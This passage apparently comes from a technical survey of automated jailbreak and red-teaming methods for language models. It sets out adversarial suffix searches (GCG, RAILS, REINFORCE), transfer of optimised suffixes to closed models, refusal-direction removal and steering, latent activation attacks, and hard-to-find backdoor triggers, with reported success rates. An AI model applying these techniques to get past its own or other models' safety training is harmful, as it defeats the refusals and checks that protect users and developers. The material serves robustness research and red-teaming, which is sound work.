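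*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) introduces RAILS, an attack that doesn't use gradients. It swaps tokens at random and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss, which it computes from the model's numerical scores for possible outputs. In its simplest form, RAILS succeeded on 42% (±4 points) of requests to Llama 2 7B, compared with 45% (±5 points) for GCG with the same suffix length and the same 250,000 evaluations. Using the gradient therefore made no clear difference on this model.

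The full version of RAILS reached a success rate of 80%. It saves every suffix it tries, then selects the 50 with the lowest loss and 50 from different stages of the search. It generates replies to these 100 prompts, uses a judge to identify the suffixes that worked, and tests up to 20 of them. With only one final attempt, the success rate was still 78%, so most of the improvement came from choosing suffixes by the replies they produced. The simple version had evidently found many working suffixes but passed over them because others had a lower loss.

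Because the program doesn't use gradients, it can also test the same string on several models that divide text into different tokens. Nurlanov and colleagues optimised suffixes on three open models together, then tried them on closed models. The suffixes succeeded on 83% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51% to Gemini Pro 1.5 and 12% to GPT-4 Turbo. A token search therefore needs scores from some model, but it doesn't need white-box access to its final target.

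The random swaps often produced suffixes that resembled familiar attacks, with fragments of role play, code or formatting instructions. Token search can evidently find some of the features that designers put into templates, even when nobody specifies them.

### Targeting a meaning

The fixed target phrase is a more serious weakness. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) shows a GCG attack on Gemma 1.1 7B in which the model had a better than 60% chance of opening with the target phrase, but then completed the reply harmlessly. The attack failed even though the suffix was nearly ideal by the search's objective.

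Their alternative rewards any harmful reply, whatever its wording:

$$\max_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid q \oplus s)}\big[R(y)\big],$$

where $R(y)$ is a judge model's estimate of the probability that reply $y$ is harmful. If the judge is accurate, the expression equals the probability of a harmful reply. The program can't compute this average exactly, so at each step it uses up to four replies $y_1, \dots, y_K$: one with the usual target phrase, one random reply, the model's most likely reply, and the likeliest harmful reply found so far. It then ranks swaps with the gradient

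$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big(R(y_i) - \bar R_{-i}\big)\, \nabla \log P(y_i \mid q \oplus s),$$

where $\bar R_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other replies. This makes replies of above-average harmfulness more likely and the rest less likely. The target therefore changes during the search to suit the model under attack.

Geisler and colleagues kept GCG's settings and compared the two objectives on 200 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark with its own trained judge. They repeated the comparison with a search over relaxed tokens. In this search, each slot holds a weighted mixture of vocabulary entries, and the program converts each mixture to a single token for testing. The table gives the ASR.

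| Target model | GCG, fixed phrase | GCG, judged replies | Relaxed tokens, fixed phrase | Relaxed tokens, judged replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

In the GCG runs, the same judge guided the search and scored the results, so some of the gain could come from exploiting that judge's mistakes. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the relaxed-token runs used one HarmBench judge for the search and another for scoring, and the ASR still rose on every model, though only slightly on Llama 2. Ordinary GCG searches the same 20-token suffixes, so it could have found most of the failures that the new objective uncovered, but it missed them.

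Another experiment on Llama 3 8B varied how the program generated swaps and which objective it used to choose among them. Random swaps did worse than gradient-ranked ones under each objective. But random swaps chosen using the new objective beat standard GCG by a wide margin, so the objective mattered more than the gradient.

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, define the target as the set $\mathcal{Y}_\Phi$ of all replies with the same meaning $\Phi$, and maximise their total probability:

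$$\max_{s} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_\Phi} P(y \mid q \oplus s).$$

Nobody can list every reply with the target meaning, so the program uses one representative reply. It also requires the prompt and reply together to be fluent, on the argument that a fluent prompt makes other wordings of the reply likely too. It builds the prompt piece by piece, whereas GCG swaps tokens in a finished suffix. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 89% over 18 models. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.7% over 26 open models for an extended version of the method. These figures can't show how much the new target contributed, because the fluency requirement and the way of building prompts also differ from GCG's. They do show that token searches need not produce gibberish.

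### Changing the activations

Activation search starts from an ordinary prompt $x$ and changes the hidden activations $f(x)$ before the rest of the model, $g$, turns them into a reply. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted attack, in which someone writes out an unwanted reply $\tilde y$ and the program looks for a change $\delta$ that makes it likely. With a change that the program simply adds, the problem is

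$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde y\big), \qquad L = -\log P(\tilde y).$$

The untargeted attack that Casper and colleagues used pushes the model away from the correct reply without specifying where it should go.

Projected gradient descent solves this problem approximately. The program begins with $\delta = 0$ or a small random change, runs the model, and computes how the loss varies with each number in $\delta$. It takes a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and shrinks the result if it has become too large:

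$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta^{(t)} - \eta\, \nabla_\delta L\big), \qquad \Pi_\epsilon(v) = v \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|}\right).$$

For instance, if the bound is 1 and a step leads to the change (0.9, 1.2), which has length 1.5, the program scales it back to (0.6, 0.8). It then computes a new gradient from there and repeats the process.

Every point within the bound is a valid candidate, so the program can follow the gradient directly instead of testing hundreds of swaps, and the attack takes very little compute. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) needed 10 runs of the model and 10 gradient computations for an attack on a prompt's embeddings. They compare this with R2D2, an adversarial training method that uses a much shortened version of GCG and still needs 2,565 runs and 5 gradient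 computations per attack. A full GCG search needs about a hundred times as many runs as the shortened version.

A candidate change to the activations is also far larger than a suffix. For a 50-token prompt and a model with 4,096 numbers per position, changing one layer involves 204,800 adjustable numbers, and changing four layers involves 819,200.

| Attack | Where it acts | What the program fits |
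|---|---|---|
| Bounded embedding attack | The embeddings of the prompt's tokens | A small change to each embedding, for each prompt |
| Soft suffix | Extra slots after the prompt | A vector for each slot, which need not match any token |
| Hidden-layer attack | The residual stream after one or more layers | A change for each attacked position and layer, for each prompt |
| Steering with a fixed direction | Usually the residual stream | Nothing for each prompt; the direction comes from earlier examples |

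A relaxed-token search also works with continuous numbers and can use projected gradient descent. It is still a token search because it repeatedly converts its candidates into tokens and returns a prompt that someone could send.

### The layer, the bound and the positions

The layer at which an attack changes the activations determines which of the model's computations it can alter. A change to the embeddings passes through every layer, but a change after layer 12 can't affect what the first 12 layers computed from the prompt. Suppose a model with a backdoor detects its trigger in the first 10 layers and records the result in the residual stream. An embedding attack has to find embeddings that set off this detector, but an attack after layer 12 could write the result directly into the residual stream, which may take a much smaller change.

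An attack on a very late layer has a different limitation. As the model writes its reply, it takes information from the prompt through attention, which moves information between positions. A change to the prompt's activations can affect the reply only through the remaining layers, and after the last layer, only a change at the final position has any effect. Sheshadri and colleagues found that attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one, and settled on four evenly spaced layers, each with its own bound.

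The bound $\epsilon$ sets how much the attack can achieve. For small changes,

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L \approx L_0 - \epsilon\, \|\nabla_\delta L\|,$$

where $L_0$ is the loss without an attack and the gradient is the one at $\delta = 0$. Doubling a small bound therefore roughly doubles the reduction in loss. A bound that is too tight will miss real weaknesses, while a very loose one may let the attack force almost any reply out of almost any model, which reveals little about that model in particular.

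No single value of $\epsilon$ suits every model, because activations differ in size. Xhonneux and colleagues set theirs to between 5% and 10% of the average size of a token's embedding, while Sheshadri and colleagues tried several bounds and selected one. The total change allowed also depends on whether the bound applies to each position or to the whole prompt. If each of $n$ positions may change by up to $\epsilon$, the whole prompt can change by up to $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, so a 100-token prompt can change ten times as much in total as a single token.

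The choice of positions determines how directly the attack controls the reply. Sheshadri and colleagues changed activations only at the prompt's positions, so the model had to produce the unwanted reply from an altered representation of the prompt. Changing activations at the reply's positions as well would let the attack push the model toward each word of the reply. A practical reason not to do so is that, in training, the attack aims for a harmful reply while the model learns to give a harmless one, so changes fitted to the words of one reply would not match the words of the other.

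### Steering with a fixed direction

A steering vector is a direction $v$ that someone adds to the residual stream with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

A common way to find the direction is to compare examples that show a behaviour with examples that don't. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, describes two versions. Activation Addition subtracts the activations of one example from those of another. Contrastive Activation Addition averages the difference over $N$ pairs:

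$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-})\big).$$

To make a model answer in German, Akar paired German questions and answers with their English counterparts. For refusals, he compared harmful requests with harmless ones, then used a negative $\alpha$ to push the model away from refusing.

It is also possible to remove a direction instead of adding one. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, give the formula

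$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r,$$

where $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The dot product measures how much of that direction is present, and the subtraction takes exactly that much out.

Once the direction is fixed, the search is mainly over the steering strength and the layers and positions where it is applied. Akar tried four strengths to suppress refusals in Gemma 2 2B, and the model complied with 23%, 50%, 50% and 41% of 22 harmful requests as the strength rose. Stronger steering isn't always more effective, since large changes can also damage the reply.

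Steering applies the same direction to every prompt, while projected gradient descent can find a different change for each one. A single direction is easy to reuse and interpret, but it will miss a failure that needs different directions for different requests. Steering also requires someone to know the behaviour well enough to collect examples of it first.

### Looking for text with the same effect

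Akar searched for text that has the same effect as a steering vector, using a modified GCG that keeps the token swaps and replaces the target phrase with target activations. The program first steers the model and records its activations $a^{*}$ at the tokens that the chat format inserts between the prompt and the reply. It then looks for a suffix that brings the unsteered model's activations close to these:

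$$\min_{s} \sum_{\ell} \sum_{p} \big\| a_{\ell,p}(q \oplus s) - a^{*}_{\ell,p} \big\|^2,$$

summed over four layers $\ell$ and those positions $p$.

This worked well for German. On Gemma 2 2B, the steering vector produced German answers to 90% of 30 English prompts, and the suffixes did so for 87%. Three other small models answered in German between 97% and 100% of the time. Ordinary GCG with a fixed German opening reached only 37% on Gemma, so here too the objective limited the search more than the restriction to tokens did.

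The results for refusals were weaker. Steering made Gemma comply with 50% of the harmful requests and the suffixes made it comply with 27%, according to HarmBench's judge. A simpler test, which only checks for stock refusal phrases, gave 82% and 91% respectively. Many suffixes had stopped the model from using its usual refusals without getting it to provide harmful content. Running the search for twice as long raised the judge's figures for the suffixes from 27% to 32% on Gemma and from 41% to 55% on a small Qwen model. These are gains of only one and three successes out of 22 requests, but they suggest that some of the shortfall was a search miss.

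Cakar and colleagues searched for suffixes that suppress the refusal direction, penalising activations that contained any of it. On Llama 2 7B, HarmBench's judge rated 62% of replies harmful when the direction was removed and 4% with the best suffix. Phrase matching gave rates of 98% and 91%, but it also counted 39% of replies as harmful when there was no attack.

Each search ran for only 200 steps, which was probably too few for any of the suffix searches, since ordinary GCG scored 0% under the same conditions. The gap between 62% and 4% therefore doesn't show that text can't suppress refusals in this model. The evidence is also mixed on where to suppress the direction. *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, an earlier version of the study, reported that suppressing it at a single layer and position worked better than suppressing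 it everywhere. In the 2026 version, suppressing it everywhere worked better when scored by phrase matching, but when scored by HarmBench's judge, the single site got 4% and suppression everywhere got 1%.

Akar also measured how restricting the search to real tokens affects an attack's success. At strength 1, a soft suffix of 20 freely chosen vectors made Gemma answer in German 97% of the time, compared with 53% for 20 real tokens aimed at the same activations. At strength 2 on the small Qwen model, the real tokens did better, succeeding 97% of the time compared with 70% for the soft suffix. Many of the soft suffix's failures there were empty replies, probably because it matched the target so closely that it pushed the activations to extreme values.

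### Predictions about what each search will miss

The ways these searches work suggest several predictions, most of which the experiments above were not designed to test.

A suffix search never changes the user's request, so it should miss failures that depend on how the request is worded. This limit comes from the suffix format, since a token search could in principle change every word. Zou and colleagues provide some early evidence. One of them reworded requests on which the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, spending up to 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them to work. The suffixes themselves depend less on the specific request. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that a suffix GCG finds for one request on one model can also work on other requests and models.

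The suffix search should also miss failures that develop over a conversation. A suffix can contain text that looks like another turn, but the model doesn't reply in between, so the search can't represent a failure that depends on the model's own earlier answers. Like PAIR and TAP, it will also miss any harm for which nobody supplied a request.

Even a short exact trigger can be hard for a token search to find. Suppose a backdoor responds only to two particular tokens side by side. A random 20-token suffix has 19 neighbouring pairs, each of which matches with probability $1/32{,}000^2$, so 256,000 random candidates would contain the trigger about 0.005 times on average. The same number of random swaps would insert a single-token trigger about eight times. Gradients would help little with the pair, since neither token alone changes the loss.

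Activation search should be better at revealing that such a backdoor exists, because it can imitate the trigger's internal effect without finding the trigger. The developer therefore doesn't learn what text to look for. This matters less if the developer only wants to train the behaviour away, but it leaves a red team without a prompt to report. A targeted attack also needs an example of the unwanted reply, so a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does may have no target.

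An activation search should also miss failures whose internal states are far from those of its starting prompts. A 30-token prompt gives the search 30 positions to change, and it can't add the hundreds more that a long document or conversation would create. The search might imitate the effect of those extra positions on the reply, but only within the bound. Researchers could test this by keeping the bound fixed and adding starting prompts of a different kind, such as long conversations. New failures would mean that the original prompts had been limiting the search.

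Some of the activations that an activation search finds probably can't be produced by any prompt, like the steered states in Mishra and colleagues' proof. But whether a finding can be turned into a working prompt also depends on the conversion method. When Akar replaced each vector in his soft suffixes with the nearest real token, none of the resulting prompts produced German, although his direct search over tokens had found suffixes that produced German for most of the same prompts.

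## Theory: which failures each search space contains

For each of the four representations, we can write down the set of candidates and work out much of what it contains before running any program.

### The four sets in one notation

Let $V$ be the vocabulary and $K$ the largest number of tokens the model accepts. Every candidate ends up as a pair $(x, \delta)$, where $x$ is a text of up to $K$ tokens and $\delta$ is a change that the program adds to the model's activations. Someone typing into a chat window can only produce pairs with $\delta = 0$. The reachable set of a search is the set of pairs it can produce:

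$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{template}} &= \{(\tau(a_1,\dots,a_m),\,0) : a_i \in A_i\}\\
R_{\text{free}} &= \{(x,\,0) : p(x) > 0\}\\
R_{\text{token}} &= \{(q \oplus s,\,0) : s \in V^k\}\\
R_{\text{activation}} &= \{(x_0,\,\delta) : x_0 \in D,\ \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\}
\end{aligned}
$$

In the first line, $A_i$ holds the options for slot $i$, and $\tau$ assembles the chosen options into a text. In the second, $p(x)$ is the probability that the attacker model writes $x$. The token search adds a suffix $s$ to a fixed request $q$, and the activation search starts from a prompt $x_0$ in a collection $D$.

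For a given failure, let $F$ be the set of all pairs that produce it. A structural miss means that the reachable set and $F$ share no members, and a search miss means that they overlap where the search seldom lands. An unrealisable finding is a pair in $F$ whose internal state no pair of the form $(x, 0)$ produces.

A template with 10 topics, 12 roles, 8 settings and 20 persuasion techniques gives 10 × 12 × 8 × 20 = 19,200 attacks. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives $128{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{102}$. The free-form set is larger still. A language model gives almost every token some probability at every step, so nearly every text has $p(x) > 0$, and there are about $10^{1021}$ texts of 200 tokens alone. An activation search has infinitely many candidates in theory, but a computer that stores 4,096 16-bit numbers per position can represent at most $2^{65{,}536}$,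 or about $10^{19{,}728}$, at a single position, and the bound $\epsilon$ excludes many of those.

A larger set need not yield more failures. The chance of at least one hit depends on the number of tries and on the probability $\varphi$ that each one hits a failure, not on the size of the set. If 1% of the 19,200 templated attacks work, a program can try them all and find all 192. If $10^{50}$ of the suffixes work, that is only one in $10^{52}$, and random sampling would almost certainly never find one. GCG's budget of 256,000 evaluations would cover the template grid 13 times but only a negligible fraction of the suffixes. Token search works in practice because its objective steers it toward suffixes far better than random ones. So $\varphi$ depends on the objective and on how the search makes new candidates, as well as on what the set contains.

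### A worked example

Suppose a shop's assistant knows a made-up discount code and leaks it only if the customer gives an order number ending in 7 after mentioning travel in an earlier turn. Meeting only one of these conditions doesn't change its replies.

| Search | Order number ending in 7 | Earlier turn about travel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template without slots for either | No | No | Structural miss |
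| Template with a slot for each | Yes | Yes | Found by trying every combination |
| Free-form, single prompts | Yes | No | Structural miss |
| Free-form, whole conversations | Yes | Yes | Found if the budget is large enough |
| Suffix on a single request | Yes | No | Structural miss |
| Suffix after a conversation about travel | Yes | Already there | Possible, often a search miss |
| Activation search | Can imitate its effect | Can imitate its effect | The code may leak, but the conditions stay unknown |

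The template search can find the leak only if the template has slots for both the order number's final digit and the earlier topic. Ten digits and 12 topics give 120 combinations, one of which leaks the code. With only the digit slot added, the search would produce no leaks, and the designer might wrongly conclude that order numbers don't matter.

A free-form search that writes whole conversations can meet both conditions by chance. Suppose one conversation in 50 includes an order number, one in ten of those numbers ends in 7, and one in ten of those conversations mentioned travel earlier. Then one conversation in 5,000 triggers the leak, and 1,000 tries find it with probability $1-(1-1/5{,}000)^{1{,}000}$, about 18%. A 95% chance takes about 15,000 tries. Feedback doesn't help the attacker model, since a conversation that meets one condition scores no better than one that meets neither.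 But if someone tells the attacker to include an order number every time, the rate rises to one in 100, and 1,000 tries are almost certain to succeed. That instruction works like a template slot, and someone would have to suspect that order numbers matter to write it.

A suffix can contain an order number, but only in the current turn. It might imitate an earlier turn, but this example requires a real one. Starting from a conversation about travel removes that obstacle. If the conversation already includes an order number and the search can change its last digit, it needs at most ten tries. If the search has to write "my order number is" and a suitable number into an unrelated suffix, it may never do so, because writing part of that phrase works no better than writing none of it.

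As with a backdoor, an activation search could set the internal signal that releases the code even when neither condition is met, so the developer wouldn't learn which conditions cause the leak.

The activation search can produce false leads. Suppose the assistant instead leaks the code only if a single order number ends in both 7 and 8. That is impossible, so no text can trigger the leak, but the search could still write the same signal and obtain the code. Its result would look the same as for the earlier assistant, which does leak the code to customers.

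### Why steered states match no prompt

Mishra and colleagues prove that steering a model almost surely puts it in an internal state that no prompt produces. They assume that there are only countably many prompts and that different prompts almost surely produce different activations.

A model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context can receive only a finite number of prompts. At a given layer and position, each prompt produces one point in activation space, so text can reach only a finite number of points in a space with thousands of dimensions.

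Steering a prompt $x$ with a vector $v$ gives the same state as another prompt $x'$ only if $v = h(x') - h(x)$, where $h$ is the activation at the position in question. There are finitely many such differences, so a steering vector drawn at random from a continuous range equals one of them with probability zero.

Real steering vectors aren't random, though. People compute them from the model's own activations, so they might line up with the differences between prompts. To deal with this, Mishra and colleagues build on the second premise, which comes from Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. For two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, consider the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's parameters $\theta$:

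$$D(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2 .$$

Most modern models consist entirely of smooth operations, so $D$ is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw of parameters misses with probability one. A single choice of parameters that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand, for instance by making an attention head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. They also prove that gradient descent can't move the parameters onto the measure-zero set in a finite number of steps, as long as each step size is below 1.

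The result applies to whole prompts, not to the model's individual parts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that several transformer components, such as normalisation layers, map different vectors to the same output. A model is therefore invertible only on inputs that are real text. Someone could also deliberately create an exception by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

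Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were identical, though some were close. In Llama 3.1 8B, the nearest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers use finite precision. With 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, a position has $2^{65{,}536}$ possible states. There are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share a state, though nobody is likely to find such a pair by chance. Nikolaou and colleagues list rounding among the possible exceptions to the theorem, but they found no shared states in tests with parameters rounded to 4 or 8 bits.

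For the last step, Mishra and colleagues replace $D$ with a function that is zero only when steering produces a match:

$$C(\theta) = \|h(x';\theta) - h(x;\theta) - v(\theta)\|^2 .$$

Here $v(\theta)$ is the average activation over one set of example prompts minus the average over another. It is as smooth as the rest of the model, so again one setting of the parameters with $C > 0$ proves that matches have probability zero. The construction needs at least two prompts in each set, because with one in each, adding $v$ to the second prompt's activation gives exactly the first's. It also assumes that the prompts don't all have the same length and that no set has a position where all its prompts have the same token.

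This last assumption is doubtful in practice, since chat formats open every prompt with the same special tokens. The published construction doesn't cover that case, but the conclusion probably still holds, because it could fail only if the match held for every possible setting of the parameters.

Another of their theorems concerns a vector chosen to make the states match at one position. Adding the same vector at the next position almost surely fails to make the states match there. But an activation search can fit a separate change for every position, and the theorem doesn't apply to that.

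### Looking for a matching prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues used injectivity to build SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one produces the observed state, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error.

Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on three models with up to about a billion parameters. They used ten prompts with a steering vector that suppresses refusals and ten with one that gives the model an evil persona. SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token every time on steered ones. When they took the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually got the original prompt, which produced the unsteered reply.

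This is fairly weak evidence about prompts in general. SipIt assumes a prompt of the same length, and only one token can affect the state at the first position, so there is only one candidate state per vocabulary token. Adding a vector there would almost certainly produce a state that matches none of them, even if some much longer prompt came close to it.

The in-context test mentioned earlier, in which long prompts got a small Llama model past its refusals, doesn't assume a fixed length, but its scoring only checked for refusal phrases. In the sample that Mishra and colleagues print, the prompt gave 64 examples and then asked for a program to break into a secure network. The model responded by describing a social media program that promotes a secure network. It stopped refusing, but it is less clear that it gave harmful help.

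A copying test shows more clearly that a model can produce the same output from a different internal state. A small Llama model, shown the steered reply and told to repeat it, did so word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones. The attacker gains nothing from this, since the reply was already in the prompt.

The reachable sets also limit what the earlier figures for the LAT-trained Llama 3 8B show. The simple prompt attack forces the reply to open with one compliant word and has one candidate for each of 572 requests, so its 0% success rate shows only that those 572 texts fail. The 91% success rate under steering was measured on states that almost surely match no text.

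### Close enough to behave the same

Mishra and colleagues correctly conclude that success at steering a model doesn't imply that the model is vulnerable to prompts. But the theorem doesn't establish that the model is safe from prompts either. Prompts could miss almost every steered state and still come close to all of them, just as multiples of 0.01 miss almost every number between 0 and 1, even though each of those numbers is within 0.005 of a multiple.

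Close is often good enough, because many states lead to the same output. Suppose the model's top choice for the next token leads the runner-up by a score of $m$, and moving the state by a distance $r$ changes any token's score by at most $Lr$. The lead then shrinks by at most $2Lr$, so every state within

$$r < \frac{m}{2L}$$

gives the same next token. To know whether a prompt can reproduce one step of the steered behaviour, one would have to know whether any prompt lands in that region, or in some other region with the same output. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

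Some evidence suggests that effective steering moves a model's activations much further than ordinary prompts do. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports steering vectors that made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translate English into Spanish. These vectors were, respectively, 77 and 26 times as large as the typical change in activation between a prompt that demonstrated the task correctly and one with its answers shuffled. They had little effect when scaled down to that size. These are only two settings, chosen because steering worked well in them, and neither concerns refusals. Still, they are a reason not to assume that some prompt can bring the model close to every successful steered state.

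### Copying a prompt through the activations

A red team has equal reason to ask the reverse question, whether an activation search that starts from a harmless prompt $x$ can find a failure that some prompt $x'$ causes.

For the next token, it can, if the two prompts have the same length and the search may change every position. With $f$ for the layers up to $\ell$ and $g$ for the rest, the search can choose

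$$\delta = f(x') - f(x), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad g(f(x) + \delta) = g(f(x')).$$

The upper layers receive exactly what they would have received from $x'$, and the model chooses its next token accordingly.

After that, the copy starts to fail. To write the second token of the reply, the model runs the first one through all its layers. In the layers up to $\ell$, this new token attends to the activations of the original prompt, because the program made its change only after layer $\ell$. In the layers above, it attends to those of the copied prompt. The reply therefore comes from a mixture of the two prompts, and the later the layer, the more of the computation uses the original prompt. A change to the embeddings avoids this because there are no layers below it. An unbounded embedding attack can reproduce any prompt of equal length for the whole reply.

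A bound of $\epsilon$ around the starting prompt $x$ excludes every prompt $x'$ for which $\|f(x') - f(x)\| > \epsilon$. The search also can't reach prompts of a different length, since it can't add positions to $x$.

Restricting the positions can be just as limiting. Shih and colleagues took a prompt whose examples had shuffled answers and replaced its final-token activation at one layer with the one from the prompt with correct answers. This produced less than 2% of the gain from replacing the activation at that layer and every later one, probably because the later layers still attended to the shuffled examples at the other positions.

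In a different experiment, Shih and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters to write down the running state of a puzzle after each move. At one token, they changed the activations within only 16 dimensions, so that the model's internal record differed from the written text. The model then applied the next move to the altered record 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same kind. So an activation search has a good chance of imitating a record such as "the order number ends in 7" with a small change if the model stores it compactly in one place, but may need a much larger change if the record is spread over many positions.

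The case for unrestricted embeddings goes further than copying real prompts. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that the standard building blocks of GPT-style transformers are surjective, meaning that every possible output vector has some input that produces it. The idea fits in a few lines. Such a block computes $y = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where $f$ now stands for the block's own computation and $\mathrm{LN}$ is a normalisation that keeps its result within a fixed size. The added term therefore can't exceed some size $B$. For any desired $y$, the function

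$$x \mapsto y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

maps a ball of radius $\|y\| + B$ into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some $x$ in the ball stays where it is, and this $x$ is the input that produces $y$.

The two results are compatible because Jiang and Haghtalab allow any sequence of vectors as input, while Mishra and colleagues allow only sequences of real tokens. In principle, an attacker who can supply embeddings can therefore produce any final state, including states that no typed prompt can produce. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that a suitable input may exist even if no one can find it efficiently.

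### How much a change can dictate

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much output an attacker can dictate by changing a given number of activations. He picked a random context and a random sequence of target tokens, then searched for a change to the embeddings of the first $a$ tokens that made the model output the whole sequence exactly. The longest sequence that succeeded half the time followed

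$$t_{\max} = \kappa\, \frac{f a}{n},$$

where $f$ is the fraction of each embedding's numbers that the search may change, and $n$ is the number of contexts on which a single change has to work at once, each with its own target. The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one token's activations can dictate.

In the Pythia family of models, $\kappa$ ranged from 24 in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, to 128 in one with 1.4 billion. It was 105 in the largest, with 2.8 billion. Fixing one output token took between 15 and 24 adjustable numbers. The effect weakened slowly with distance. In the smallest model, changing a single token's activations still fixed about eight output tokens after about 2,000 tokens of unrelated text.

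Real tokens gave much less control. In the smallest model, Fort replaced the first tokens of the context one at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position, and needed roughly 8 to 12 of them to force one chosen output token. A search that could revise earlier choices might have needed fewer. Most of the gap exists because a token holds less information than an embedding. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 16 bits, whereas its embedding in this model holds 512 numbers of 16 bits each. Fort found that the two kinds of input gave the same control per bit, to within a factor of about two.

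Suppose an attack has to force a compliant opening of ten tokens on the 1.4-billion-parameter model. By the formula, it needs to control about 8% of the numbers in a single embedding. An activation search that may change every position of a 50-token prompt can change more than 600 times as many numbers. If it succeeds without a tight bound on the size of the change, the change may simply have encoded the desired words, which would work on a safe model too. Fort's procedure sets no such bound, and he didn't test models trained to refuse, so his figures can't show which bound would separate weak models from strong ones.

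His work also qualifies the claim that users can't reach the activations. Some models convert images into vectors and insert these directly among the text embeddings, and some retrieval systems do the same with documents. Whoever supplies the image or document then partly controls vectors that don't have to match any token. The proof about steered states covers only text prompts, so in these models a user can reach more states than the proof includes.

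### Triggers that are hard to compute

Some failures are in the reachable set of every sufficiently flexible text search but are impossible to find in practice. In an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The model can check a proposed answer by multiplying, but the search has to factor the number to trigger the failure. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses this example. Nobody had published the factors at the time, but if someone did so later, the model would misbehave in use after passing every test.

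Each factor has about 309 digits. If a token holds at most three digits, even one factor takes at least 103 tokens, so the failure is a structural miss for a 20-token suffix, which is too short to contain it. A free-form search or a long enough suffix can contain the failure, so failing to find it there is a search miss. A larger budget helps only if it is enough to factor the number, and partial answers earn no reward.

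Hubinger generalises the example from cryptography to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. For instance, a model trained on web text might check for a date later than its training. Testers can type such a date, but they can't easily invent convincing future events to go with it.

Relaxed adversarial training, Christiano's proposal, lets the adversary describe a situation instead of producing it. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a valid description, or pseudo-input, even though nobody can write the input itself. In Hubinger's version, the adversary looks for a description $\alpha$ with a high value of

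$$P(\alpha) \cdot P(\text{unacceptable behaviour} \mid \alpha).$$

The first factor is the chance that such a situation comes up in use, which keeps the adversary from winning with situations that never occur. The second is hard to estimate because testers can't run the model on inputs they can't produce, so they have to judge from its internal workings what it would do. A change to the activations could stand in for a description, which is part of the case for LAT, but a vector doesn't provide an estimate of $P(\alpha)$.

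*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the problem mathematically precise for classifiers. One of its constructions uses digital signatures, which anyone with a public key can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The altered classifier checks whether its input contains a valid signature. If so, the attacker controls the output, and otherwise the classifier behaves like the original. Someone without the secret key can't feasibly find even one input on which the two versions differ, however often they query both, unless they break the signature scheme. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help them find others, because each new input needs a new signature.

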